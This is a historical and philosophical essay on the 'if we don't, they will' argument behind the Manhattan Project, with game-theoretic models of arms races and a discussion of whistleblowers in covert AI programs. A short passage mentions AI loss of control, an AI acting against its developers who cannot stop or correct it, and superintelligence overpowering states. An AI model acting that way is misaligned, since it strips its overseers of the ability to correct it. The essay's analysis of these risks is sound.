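# The "If We Don't, They Will" Argument among Weapons Scientists, and Whether It Would Silence AI Researchers

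## What is the "if we don't, they will" argument?

The "if we don't, they will" argument says that we should build a weapon because otherwise a rival will. Scientists joined the American atomic bomb project for this reason, hoping to build the bomb before Hitler could. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat asked why they did not quit once Germany was out of the race. Scientists and officials have made the same argument for other secret weapons programs, including the American hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union's biological weapons.

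The argument is that a rival is working on the weapon and could succeed, and that things will go better if one's own side has the weapon first, or at least no later. A scientist can accept the first claim and still reject the second, and either can stop being true while the work goes on. It is hard to tell from outside whether the argument is a scientist's real reason, because someone who would stop if the rival dropped out can make the same argument as someone who would never stop. If the stated reason no longer holds and the scientist keeps working, the reason had become a rationalization and something else was driving the work.

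### The bomb and the project that built it

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting atomic nuclei. When a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split into two roughly equal pieces, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons that can split other nuclei. If enough of the right material is together, this chain reaction grows fast enough to cause an enormous explosion. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938 (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2010), so physicists abroad had good reason to take the possibility of a German bomb seriously.

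The hard part of building an atomic bomb is getting the material. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which cannot sustain the fast chain reaction a bomb needs. Uranium-235 can, but it makes up only about 0.7 percent of the metal, and no chemical process will separate the two. The other route is plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Both routes require huge plants. Insiders therefore had some evidence about Germany's chances, since anyone who saw how much the Americans were spending could ask whether a country under bombardment and fighting on several fronts was likely to manage the same.

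The United States took both routes at once in the Manhattan Project, at a cost of about $2.2 billion. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, ran the project. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed and assembled the bombs. Arthur Compton headed reactor research at the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago. By 1944 the Met Lab had solved most of its major problems, while Los Alamos was still under time pressure. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how the slower pace in Chicago gave scientists room to discuss the world after the war. Most of the project's organized dissent came from the Met Lab.

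Gosling supplies the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 1939 | Albert Einstein writes to President Franklin Roosevelt about uranium bombs |
| 11–12 October 1939 | Roosevelt hears the letter's main points and decides to act |
| July 1941 | A British committee concludes that a bomb is feasible |
| 19 January 1942 | Roosevelt approves production of the bomb |
| 17 September 1942 | Groves takes command |
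| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| March 1943 | Researchers begin to arrive at Los Alamos |
| 7 May 1945 | German forces surrender |
| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos scientists test a plutonium bomb in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 14 August 1945 | Japan surrenders |

Scientists began work on the atomic bomb so that Hitler would not get one first, but Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test.

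### Four uses of the argument

People have used the "if we don't, they will" argument to justify starting a program, staying in it, using what it produced and keeping it secret. Each use of the argument needs different facts to support it.

The argument for starting appears in the 1939 letter, which Einstein drafted with the help of the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. Einstein (1939) devotes most of *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39* to the science, the supply of uranium ore and the need for research money, and mentions Germany only at the end. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments. This was thin evidence of a bomb program, but Gosling writes that Roosevelt approved the research because he believed the country could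 not risk leaving Hitler in sole possession of such a weapon.

Rotblat had gone through similar reasoning on his own, first in Poland and then in Liverpool. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled that the idea of a bomb occurred to him in February 1939 and that he tried to put it out of his mind, because he did not think making weapons of mass destruction was a scientist's job. The German invasion of Poland changed his mind. He reasoned that if Hitler might have a bomb, the only protection was to have one too and threaten retaliation. He said this argument allowed him to "still my conscience". This narrow version of the argument supports owning a bomb as a deterrent, but not dropping one.

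Staying in a program is a separate decision from joining it, because by then the insider has seen more. Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944 and soon concluded from the scale of the American effort that his fear of a German bomb was unfounded. He stayed for most of the year anyway, because he thought the Germans might find a shortcut. In 1939 he had feared a German bomb because much of the work leading to fission was German and he expected war. By 1944 the evidence he saw pointed the other way, and he kept working because he could not be sure. Almost any project could continue on that standard. The news late in 1944 that the Germans had given up settled the matter for him. The project's managers were willing to continue without any German threat. In a note of 27 March 1945, which Byers quotes, Groves wrote that he and the undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would remove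 "the race element" but not "the necessity for going ahead".

President Harry Truman connected the race for the bomb to its use in his radio report of 9 August 1945, excerpted on the history site Bunk. He said that the country's enemies had been looking for the bomb and that America had won the race against the Germans, then added, "Having found the bomb we have used it." The United States used it on Japan, though Byers notes it was common knowledge in the project that Japan lacked the resources to make one. A race with Germany explains why America had an atomic bomb in August 1945, but dropping it on a country outside the race needs some other justification, such as the lives that a quick end to the war might save.

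The argument for secrecy is older than the Manhattan Project. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled writing to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot on 2 February 1939 to propose that, if fission turned out to release neutrons, physicists in England, France and America should discuss it privately and publish nothing. Weart reconstructs what followed in *Scientists with a secret*. Fermi's first answer to Szilard was "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction unlikely, though he later agreed to go along with a majority. Szilard's circle then proposed to the French that authors send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, that the journals hold them back, and that cooperating laboratories in four countries exchange the results in manuscript.

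Joliot's group published anyway. Its members disliked secrecy on principle and expected a bomb to be many years away, if it ever came. They also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and if another laboratory published first, they would lose the credit and perhaps the funds for their work on nuclear power. This was another "if we don't, they will" argument, about rival laboratories instead of Hitler, and it helped defeat the plan to keep knowledge from him. It took physicists more than another year to make their self-censorship fairly complete.

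### Secrecy inside the fence

Szilard wanted scientists to withhold results from the dictatorships while still talking among themselves. The Army went further and compartmentalized the project, telling each worker only what the job required. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and everyone from scientists to construction workers signed a pledge of silence. Badge colors marked levels of clearance. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and nobody could travel between sites without permission from Groves, the only person who knew the whole project. Gosling writes that many workers found out what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

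Los Alamos was a partial exception. Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly colloquium where scientists could discuss the project's problems, and Groves complained that they discussed too much. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the two compromised by admitting scientific staff but not technicians. At the Met Lab, the Army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes. They organized seminars anyway, but one of them, John Simpson, later recalled not knowing that senior colleagues were already debating the same questions about the bomb.

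These rules also meant that workers who did not know what their plant made could not ask whether a rival justified making it. The scientists who did know had few ways to check the claim about Germany themselves. Groves, who was in charge of building the bomb, had set up his own intelligence organizations at home and overseas, which reported directly to him. He therefore also controlled much of the information about the threat that justified the bomb. This does not prove that he misused that information, but insiders who wanted to test the rival argument depended heavily on what their superiors chose to share.

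### What an insider can do

An insider is someone whose job gives them direct knowledge of a secret program. An insider who comes to doubt the work can stay silent, object internally, refuse a task, leave, or disclose what they know.

Joseph Rotblat thought most of his colleagues on the Manhattan Project had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how the bomb would be used. Some who had scruples and agreed the project should have stopped kept quiet because they feared harming their careers. Psychologists have studied how people keep doing what their own standards forbid, a process Albert Bandura named moral disengagement.

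Internal dissent means objecting through a program's own channels. In June 1945 a Met Lab committee under James Franck sent the secretary of war a report that advised against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. A year earlier the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had argued for international control of atomic energy to Roosevelt and to the British prime minister, Winston Churchill. Churchill angrily rejected the idea. According to Byers, Einstein heard of Bohr's failure and suggested that they inform leading scientists in other key countries themselves. Bohr, who would not take his objection outside the two governments, replied that they should respect wartime security.

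Refusing a task is a smaller step than leaving. A physicist might agree to work on reactors, for instance, and decline to work on the bomb itself. Both refusing and leaving meet the objection of replaceability, the claim that one person's refusal changes nothing because someone else will do the job. Leaving may not tell outsiders anything either. When Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, he was under instructions to give worry about his wife in Poland as his reason. (The circumstances were "far more complicated" than his later essay suggests, as Brown, his biographer, writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025).)

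Disclosure means telling outsiders, such as the press, a foreign state or a treaty body, what a secret program is doing. It is the only one of the five responses meant to inform the outside world. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who worked at Los Alamos and did not know of each other's spying, passed design details to the Soviet Union that helped it build the bomb. An insider can also report that a forbidden program exists without handing over any designs. The "if we don't, they will" argument counts against this kind of disclosure too, because exposure might stop one country's program while its rival's continues.

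AI researchers could one day face the same choice. Governments might agree to limit AI because they fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. One of those governments might then break the agreement through a covert program, a state-backed project hidden from other states and the public. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI that would far surpass human abilities, includes protections for whistleblowers who report such violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests offering them asylum and rates whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year, while *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls for anonymous channels. *Verifying International Agreements on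 AI* (2025) warns that a government could retaliate against employees or block and alter their messages, and stresses that employees need enough information to recognize a violation. Compartmentalization would deny them that information. If inspectors and foreign intelligence services miss a program, the few insiders who understand it may be the first or only people able to reveal it. The draft treaty argues for relying on them because they may fear the technology themselves. But a researcher who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic may also think it would be worse in a rival's hands, and that fear would be a reason to stay silent.

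## When is it a good reason, and when a rationalization?

A scientist who builds a weapon, or keeps quiet about one, because a rival would otherwise get it first is relying on four claims:

1. The rival will build the weapon if we refrain.
2. The rival having it alone is worse than our having it too.
3. Our building it makes that outcome less likely or less bad.
4. My own part in the work is therefore justified.

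### Would the rival build it anyway?

In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether to extend a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, he reasoned, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would merely have wasted money. He concluded that Britain should build. The political scientist Robert Jervis quotes the memorandum in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) and points out that Nicholson's analysis was strongly biased because it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

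An example with invented numbers shows how much that omission matters. Suppose our side loses 100 if only the rival has the weapon, 40 if both have it, 10 if only we have it and 0 if neither does. If we build, the rival will build with probability 0.9, so we lose 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 37 on average. If we refrain, the rival will build anyway with probability *p*, so we lose 100*p* on average. Building is better only if *p* is above 0.37.

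Nicholson in effect set *p* at 1, which makes the decision easy. But if *p* is one in four, the expected harm is 25 from refraining and 37 from building, even though the rival is still a real danger. "They might get it first" is true in both cases. To justify building, a scientist needs to know how likely the rival is to go ahead if we hold back. Evidence that the rival is hostile or capable only partly answers that question.

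### Is it worse if only the rival has it?

The loss of 100 is also an assumption. Jervis thinks the fear of holding back while the other side does not is the main driver of arms competition. A state that could survive a rival's temporary lead can wait and see what the rival does, because it can still respond afterwards. If the loss from a rival's lead were 50 instead of 100, the threshold would rise from 0.37 to 0.74. Jervis notes that Americans disagreed on this point when they argued over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would be catastrophic.

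The order of the losses matters as much as their size. In the example, we would rather nobody had the weapon than have it alone. Rousseau's stag hunt, which Jervis uses as a model of arms competition, has the same ranking. Hunters who cooperate will catch a stag, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag and chases a rabbit only for fear that someone else will.

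Now suppose that having the weapon alone would be a gain of 20 instead of a loss of 10. We would then want to build it whether or not the rival did, and the situation becomes what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A scientist who says "if we don't, they will" implies that the first ranking is true and that fear of the rival is the only reason to build. Someone who would want the weapon even without a rival has the second ranking, and should give a different reason.

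### Does building it help?

If our decision had no effect on the rival, building would carry an average loss of 10 + 30*p* and would be the better choice whenever *p* was above about 0.14. The threshold of 0.37 is higher because the example assumes that our building provokes the rival. Jervis uses the term "security dilemma" for the problem that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Householders can bar their windows without making their neighbors less safe, but states usually have no such option. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He overlooked the British navy's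 ability to threaten German trade and colonies.

The rival responds to what it believes we are doing, so a secret halt cannot reassure it. Suppose our side stops work and tells nobody. The rival still thinks we are building, and still builds with probability 0.9. Our average loss is now 90, compared with 37 if we had carried on. Refraining is cheap only if the rival finds out about it and believes it. (A secret weapon cannot deter anyone either, so Rotblat's reason for wanting a bomb required Hitler to know that his enemies had one.)

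Announcing the halt may not be enough. Jervis points out that even leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors, and that voicing suspicion of a partner makes others more likely to defect. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can show peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when others can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and neither kind has the advantage. Where defense has the advantage, a state must make large concessions to prove its good intentions. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on the race to build superintelligent AI, proposes verification instead. It argues that states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to, so reliable verification could remove the reason to race.

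Getting the weapon first may not improve matters for long, either. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks advocates of an AI race what they would do with a lead of a year or two. The winner would have shown its rivals that the technology was possible and given them a reason to hurry. They would catch up unless the winner was prepared to stop them by sabotage or force, or to strike a deal. Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once they knew they had no serious competitor. In the example, a short lead means that "only we have it" soon becomes "both have it", and the loss rises from 10 to 40.

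### A danger that everyone shares

So far we have counted only the danger of somebody having the weapon. Some technologies could also harm everyone, including whoever builds them. Suppose everyone suffers an additional loss of 30 if anybody builds, however many projects there are. The average loss from building is then 67. The average loss from refraining is 130*p*, since we also suffer the extra loss if the rival goes ahead. The threshold rises from 0.37 to about 0.52. If each project added its own loss of 30, so that two projects meant a loss of 60, the threshold would rise to 0.72.

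A shared hazard does not always defeat the argument. If the rival is nearly certain to build, we will face the hazard anyway, and we may as well have the weapon too. But the bigger the hazard, the more certain we must be that the rival will build. With a single hazard of 530, the threshold reaches 0.9, and building makes sense only if the rival is at least as likely to build when we refrain as when we build.

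The power that makes superintelligent AI seem worth racing for may also make the race more dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that anyone who thinks such an AI could overpower a superpower's armed forces must also think that losing control of it would threaten the state that built it.

Racing could also make the hazard larger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between teams to build the first powerful AI, and suggests that the model also fits other technologies where coming first is a large advantage. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at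 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than letting another team win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, because the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so more teams or more enmity mean less safety. If *μ* is at least *en*, capability matters enough that every team takes full precautions.

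Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* at 1.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Their own capability | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

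The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know nothing. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, so it takes more risks if a rival is close behind. An insider who tells outsiders how advanced a program is could therefore make a race more dangerous, even if telling them that the program exists would help enforce an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

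The model leaves out the choice not to build. But a team with no competitor would have no reason to cut safety, so the danger begins when a second team enters. The model also shows that scientists who exaggerate how bad a rival's success would be will accept more risk of disaster to prevent that success. If they think it would be as bad as a disaster, they have set *e* at 1.

### Does it matter who does the work?

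Even if a country should not build a weapon, a scientist may say that refusing to help would change nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in his 1973 essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism". George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist says that if George refuses, the work will continue anyway, and the job will go to someone with no scruples who will probably push the research harder.

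A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams doubts that this is right. He objects that utilitarianism leaves out an idea he connects with integrity, that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves rather than for what other people do. A utilitarian would have George treat his deepest objection as just one consideration among others, and the outcome is already decided because someone more zealous would take the job if he refused.

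Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, is more sympathetic to judging acts by their results. He discusses a scientist who admits that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical and biological weapons, but says that someone else will do it if he does not. Glover observes that people could defend almost anything this way, even working as a hired killer, since somebody will always take the job. He is not satisfied with the usual reply, "What if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a full description of the act has to include the fact that a replacement is waiting. The question is then what would happen if every scientist who was sure to be replaced took the job, and the answer is the same as for one scientist.

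Glover thinks looking at the side effects is more promising. A scientist who refuses the job could do useful work that his replacement might not have done. If he takes it, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons work. If he refuses on principle, he can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Each refusal may also encourage others, an effect Glover calls a spiral. Acts of moral independence, he writes, "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". But he concedes that side effects will not always settle the matter, since a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job.

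Williams doubts these effects. He says that George's decision is not public enough to set a precedent and that other people have probably made up their minds already. Williams has the stronger case when the program is secret, because few people will hear of a refusal and the program can disguise the reason for it. A scientist who leaves quietly loses most of the influence Glover was counting on.

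People working on a large project may also be tempted to think that their own share is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about 100 bandits who each steal a villager's lunch and feel guilty, so the next time each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, even if that fraction is too small to notice. By the same reasoning, someone who works on a bomb with several thousand others still bears some responsibility for it. Someone who argues from replacement is making a different claim, that the total harm would be the same without them.

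In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) measures a person's effect by comparing them with whoever would otherwise have the job. A charity worker who saves ten lives a week, and whose replacement would have saved nine, saves one extra life a week. By the same reasoning, a scientist who does less damage than the replacement would makes things better. MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them inefficient, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He grants that Williams may be right about George, whose deepest commitments are against the work, but thinks many people in morally doubtful jobs have no such commitment.

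Only people who behave as Schindler did can use his defense. A scientist who claims to be keeping a worse person out of the job should be working slowly, or steering the research somewhere less harmful. Glover warns that this is hard to keep up, because the habit of lying at work every day may spread to the rest of a person's life. MacAskill also accepts that such jobs can corrupt people.

The argument also depends on whether a replacement really exists. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, James Christensen examines the claim that selling weapons to an oppressive government does no harm because another country would sell them anyway. The British foreign secretary Philip Hammond made a similar claim about British tear gas that the Hong Kong police had used on protesters. Christensen replies that the other seller must be able to supply the same quantity, at the same time and at the same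 price. A scientist should ask similar questions about a replacement, because a program that takes six months to find one is delayed by six months. The excuse is weakest for the most important people in a program, because their rare expertise is the hardest to replace.

### Why disclosure is different

If I refuse to work on a weapon, the program can give my job to somebody else, but hiring a replacement doesn't undo my telling outsiders about the weapon. If I don't tell them, perhaps nobody will. When my colleagues stay silent and carry on with the work, my refusal is less useful, but my disclosure is more useful.

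When many people know a secret, someone else may disclose it if one insider does not. Suppose 200 insiders each have a 1 percent chance of exposing a program, and decide independently. The chance that at least one will is about 87 percent, so any one of them could reasonably leave it to the others. If compartmentalization leaves only ten people who know enough, the chance falls to just under 10 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because colleagues do not decide independently. If the argument about the rival persuades one of them to keep quiet, it will probably persuade the rest.

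An insider who wants to justify silence must therefore rely on the claims about the rival. If disclosure would end our program and change nothing else, the choice is the same as between building and refraining, with the same threshold of 0.37, or 0.52 with the shared hazard. Disclosure may have a better result than that if it leads to inspections that make the rival less likely to build, or a worse one if our program survives and the alarmed rival speeds up its own.

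### The test

Christensen separates two kinds of arms exporter who offer the same excuse. A conditional exporter sells to an oppressive government only when he does not expect the sale to make a difference, while an unconditional exporter sells either way. The same distinction applies to people who say "if we don't, they will", which suggests testing whether their conduct changes when their belief about the rival does.

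The thresholds show when a scientist's decision should change. A scientist who lowers the estimated chance that the rival will build from 0.9 to 0.6 can honestly keep working, because 0.6 is still above the threshold of 0.52. If the estimate falls to 0.1, the scientist needs another reason to continue. Learning that the weapon is more dangerous to everyone should also matter. In the example, when the chance that the rival will build is 0.45, building is the better choice if there is no shared hazard, but refraining is better if there is one.

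People often have another reason. A scientist might come to believe that the weapon will end a war sooner, and could be right. We should then ask when the scientist first gave the new reason, and what they would do if it stopped applying too. If one reason replaces another while the work goes on unchanged, the reasons are probably rationalizations. Someone who stays only out of fear of prison also fails the test, but their reason deserves more sympathy.

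The test works only if the person's belief can change, and some people avoid learning the facts that might change it. Christensen imagines an official who approves an arms sale without looking at the evidence, which would have supported the sale. He thinks the official still seems to have acted wrongly, because weapons can do such serious harm to innocent people that the seller ought to check. An insider who never asks what the rival is doing is in the same position, unless secrecy rules make asking impossible.

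Passing the test shows that a person is sincere, not that they are right. People sincerely feared a German bomb, and later a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and both fears were exaggerated. Someone who would build regardless of the rival may still be right about the rival. Insiders can test themselves before any news arrives by deciding what they would have to learn about the rival to stop, object or speak out. If they cannot think of anything, the rival is not their reason for carrying on.

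## Why did work on the bomb continue after Germany's defeat?

Germany was defeated before anyone had built an atomic bomb, so everyone who had joined the Manhattan Project to beat Hitler had a chance to reconsider. *“Always” the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) recounts that an American intelligence mission found late in 1944 that the German program had made almost no progress. On 23 April 1945, Groves (1945) reported in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that Germany no longer seemed to have any chance of using an atomic bomb in the war, and that he saw no prospect of a Japanese one either. Germany surrendered two weeks later.

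The work did not slow down. Hanford began separating plutonium on December 26, 1944, and first delivered some to Los Alamos in February 1945. Makhijani (2025) writes that the project's leaders sped up the work that winter to make sure the bomb would be ready for use in the war. By the end of March, the project had spent $1.49 billion. Groves planned to spend another $457 million by the end of June and $892 million the following year, though he expected "appreciable savings" if the war ended sooner.

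### Japan as the target

The project's leaders were discussing Japan as a target two years before Germany's defeat. On 5 May 1943, the Military Policy Committee, which included Groves and the government's chief science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, considered where to use the first bomb. According to the minutes, the general view was that the best target would be a Japanese fleet in the harbor of Truk, in the Pacific. General Wilhelm Styer suggested Tokyo. Somebody pointed out that the bomb should fall in deep water, so that the enemy could not easily salvage it if it failed to explode. The committee chose the Japanese because they "would not be so apt to secure knowledge from it" as the Germans, so the fear of a German bomb that had helped motivate the project was also a reason not to use the weapon on Germany.

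Makhijani calls the committee's discussion a "blue-sky exercise", because nobody could know in May 1943 how the war would stand when a bomb was ready. In August the committee still thought the Germans might finish a bomb first if the war dragged on. But later decisions also pointed toward using the bomb in the Pacific. In the second half of 1943 the head of the project's ordnance group chose the B-29 to carry the bomb, and the Air Force never intended that aircraft for Europe. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese".

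In his April 1945 memorandum, Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". But according to Time's *The Bomb That Didn’t Drop*, he later claimed that Roosevelt had said on 30 December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge, that he was willing to use the bomb on Germany if necessary. The historian Alex Wellerstein warns in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Groves's late recollections are "self-justifying to a fault". The documents from 1943 and 1944 fit the memorandum better than the later claim, although "always" is probably too strong.

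Many scientists thought they were making a bomb to use against Germany, and they seem not to have known that the people in charge were already preparing to use it elsewhere. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani in 1995 that he was "amazed" by the 1943 minutes, because until Germany surrendered he had believed it was the first target. Glenn Seaborg, who led the team that first isolated plutonium, had thought the same. Both men were recalling events from fifty years earlier, but their accounts agree, and the project's secrecy rules would explain why they didn't know.

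### New reasons for the same work

The project's leaders had always wanted the bomb for the advantage it would give them in the war, as well as to avoid falling behind Germany. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that successful use of the bomb "might be determining in the war effort", and that it would be very serious if the enemy got there first. Secretary of War Stimson, in *Why We Used Atomic Bomb*, also recalled both the fear of a German lead and the advantage of being first. These men still had a reason to continue after Germany's collapse, but a scientist who had joined only because of Hitler needed a new one.

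On 27 March 1945 the undersecretary of war, Robert Patterson, asked Groves whether anyone showed signs of "flinching" from the use of the bomb. Groves said he had heard of none. In the note that Byers quotes, he added that backing out would make a "complete mess" and disgrace everyone who had approved, pushed for or merely allowed the project. In the same conversation, the two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. The only argument for going ahead in the quoted passage is the embarrassment of stopping.

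Groves's 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, places Patterson's question after the German surrender, according to the extracts printed in Isegoria's *American strategy was based upon the assumption* (2025). If he meant the same conversation, his own note shows that it took place about six weeks before the surrender. The two men had therefore agreed to carry on before Germany surrendered. Groves also conceded in the memoir that the more the government spent on the bomb, the more committed it became to using it. James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization, was worried about the money too. On 3 March he had warned Roosevelt that if the project failed it would face "relentless investigation and criticism".

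Groves gave Stimson better reasons in April. He argued that the bomb would end the war sooner and save American lives, and that a continued American lead would make the country safer and help preserve world peace. Two days later the two men briefed Truman, who had been president for less than two weeks. Stimson (1945), in *Memo of Discussion with Truman*, emphasized the coming peace more. He wrote that if the United States could solve the problem of the weapon's proper use, it could bring the world into a pattern that would save both peace and civilization. He also warned that the American monopoly would almost certainly not last.

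The Soviet Union became a new rival. In his April 1945 memorandum, Groves listed Russia as an ally but reported that Russian agents had been seeking information about the project since early 1943. Szilard later recalled Byrnes saying that the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable" in Eastern Europe. In *Groves interview Fred Freed* (1963), the transcript of a television interview, Groves said that almost from the start he had wanted to keep the project's secrets from Russia because he saw it as a future enemy. The memorandum confirms that he was worried about Soviet spying, but not that he had planned for a Soviet enemy since the beginning.

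The Soviets were more likely than the Japanese to build a bomb, but American actions affected how hard the Soviets tried. Makhijani notes that Stalin had only a small program before Hiroshima and an all-out one afterwards. Japan was never a serious competitor. Byers points out that separating enough uranium-235 would have taken hundreds of tonnes of ore and a tenth of the country's electrical capacity.

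Groves had given saving lives as a reason in writing more than three months before Hiroshima, so officials did not invent it afterward. But Byers quotes the US Strategic Bombing Survey's 1946 conclusion that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the bomb. The reason would also no longer apply once Japan surrendered, and Groves intended to continue the work even after both Germany and Japan were defeated. His memorandum called for "continuous, vigorous and extensive research" after the war, including work on improving the bomb.

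### Wilson's meeting

Robert Wilson, the physicist who headed the research division at Los Alamos, tried to get his colleagues to discuss whether they should continue working on the bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he described putting up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", the laboratory's code word for the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with Army security. Wilson held the meeting anyway and invited Oppenheimer. About twenty people gathered in the cyclotron building and asked why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

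Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. He pointed out that the Allies would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and asked whether it would be good for them to do so without knowing about the atomic bomb. The others thought not, because the delegates would be planning the peace unaware of a weapon that any country might eventually build. They also suspected that the military would keep the bomb secret after the war unless it had been dramatically demonstrated. By the end they generally agreed that they should build and demonstrate the bomb, if only so that the peace would be planned with full knowledge of it.

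This is a serious argument that does not depend on Germany, but it had a deadline. The United Nations conference opened on 25 April 1945. Groves had earlier hoped to have an implosion bomb by late spring, so a demonstration in time may have seemed possible when Wilson's group met. By 23 April, Groves expected the first test in July. The delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, almost three weeks before the test. Wilson did not describe anyone calling another meeting when the deadline passed. The argument also did not support bombing a city without a demonstration first.

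Wilson thought the meeting was "probably between January and April of 1945". He first said that the war in Europe had already been won, then corrected himself to say that they had been confident it would be. If he was right that the San Francisco conference was still to come, they met before 25 April. The meeting is therefore not evidence of how scientists reacted to the German surrender. His account is also one person's recollection, 37 years later, of what twenty people said.

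By then Wilson called the conclusion they had reached "the rationalization". He had been a pacifist before the war and became one again afterwards, refusing all secret work, and he and Oppenheimer quarreled bitterly over this. But his regret was mixed with pride. In *A Reluctant Division Leader*, he recalls that in March 1945 his division took on measuring the nuclear effects of the first test, with only three or four months to prepare, and he was still proud of how his colleagues had done it. The matter he says is on his conscience in the memoir is a dangerous laboratory practice. He had complained about it but did not pursue it further, and he thought it later cost two lives.

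### A real war, or momentum?

Most scientists at Los Alamos do not seem to have reconsidered their work when Germany surrendered. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Veterans Reflect on the Bomb*, Evelyne Litz, who worked there, remembered soldiers driving jeeps up and down the hills with their horns blaring, and about twenty people drinking wine in her house. Lilli Hornig, also at Los Alamos, recalled in the same collection that "a lot of the people left right away" once the European war was over. But she named nobody, and Makhijani writes that no scientist quit over Germany's defeat; Rotblat had already left.

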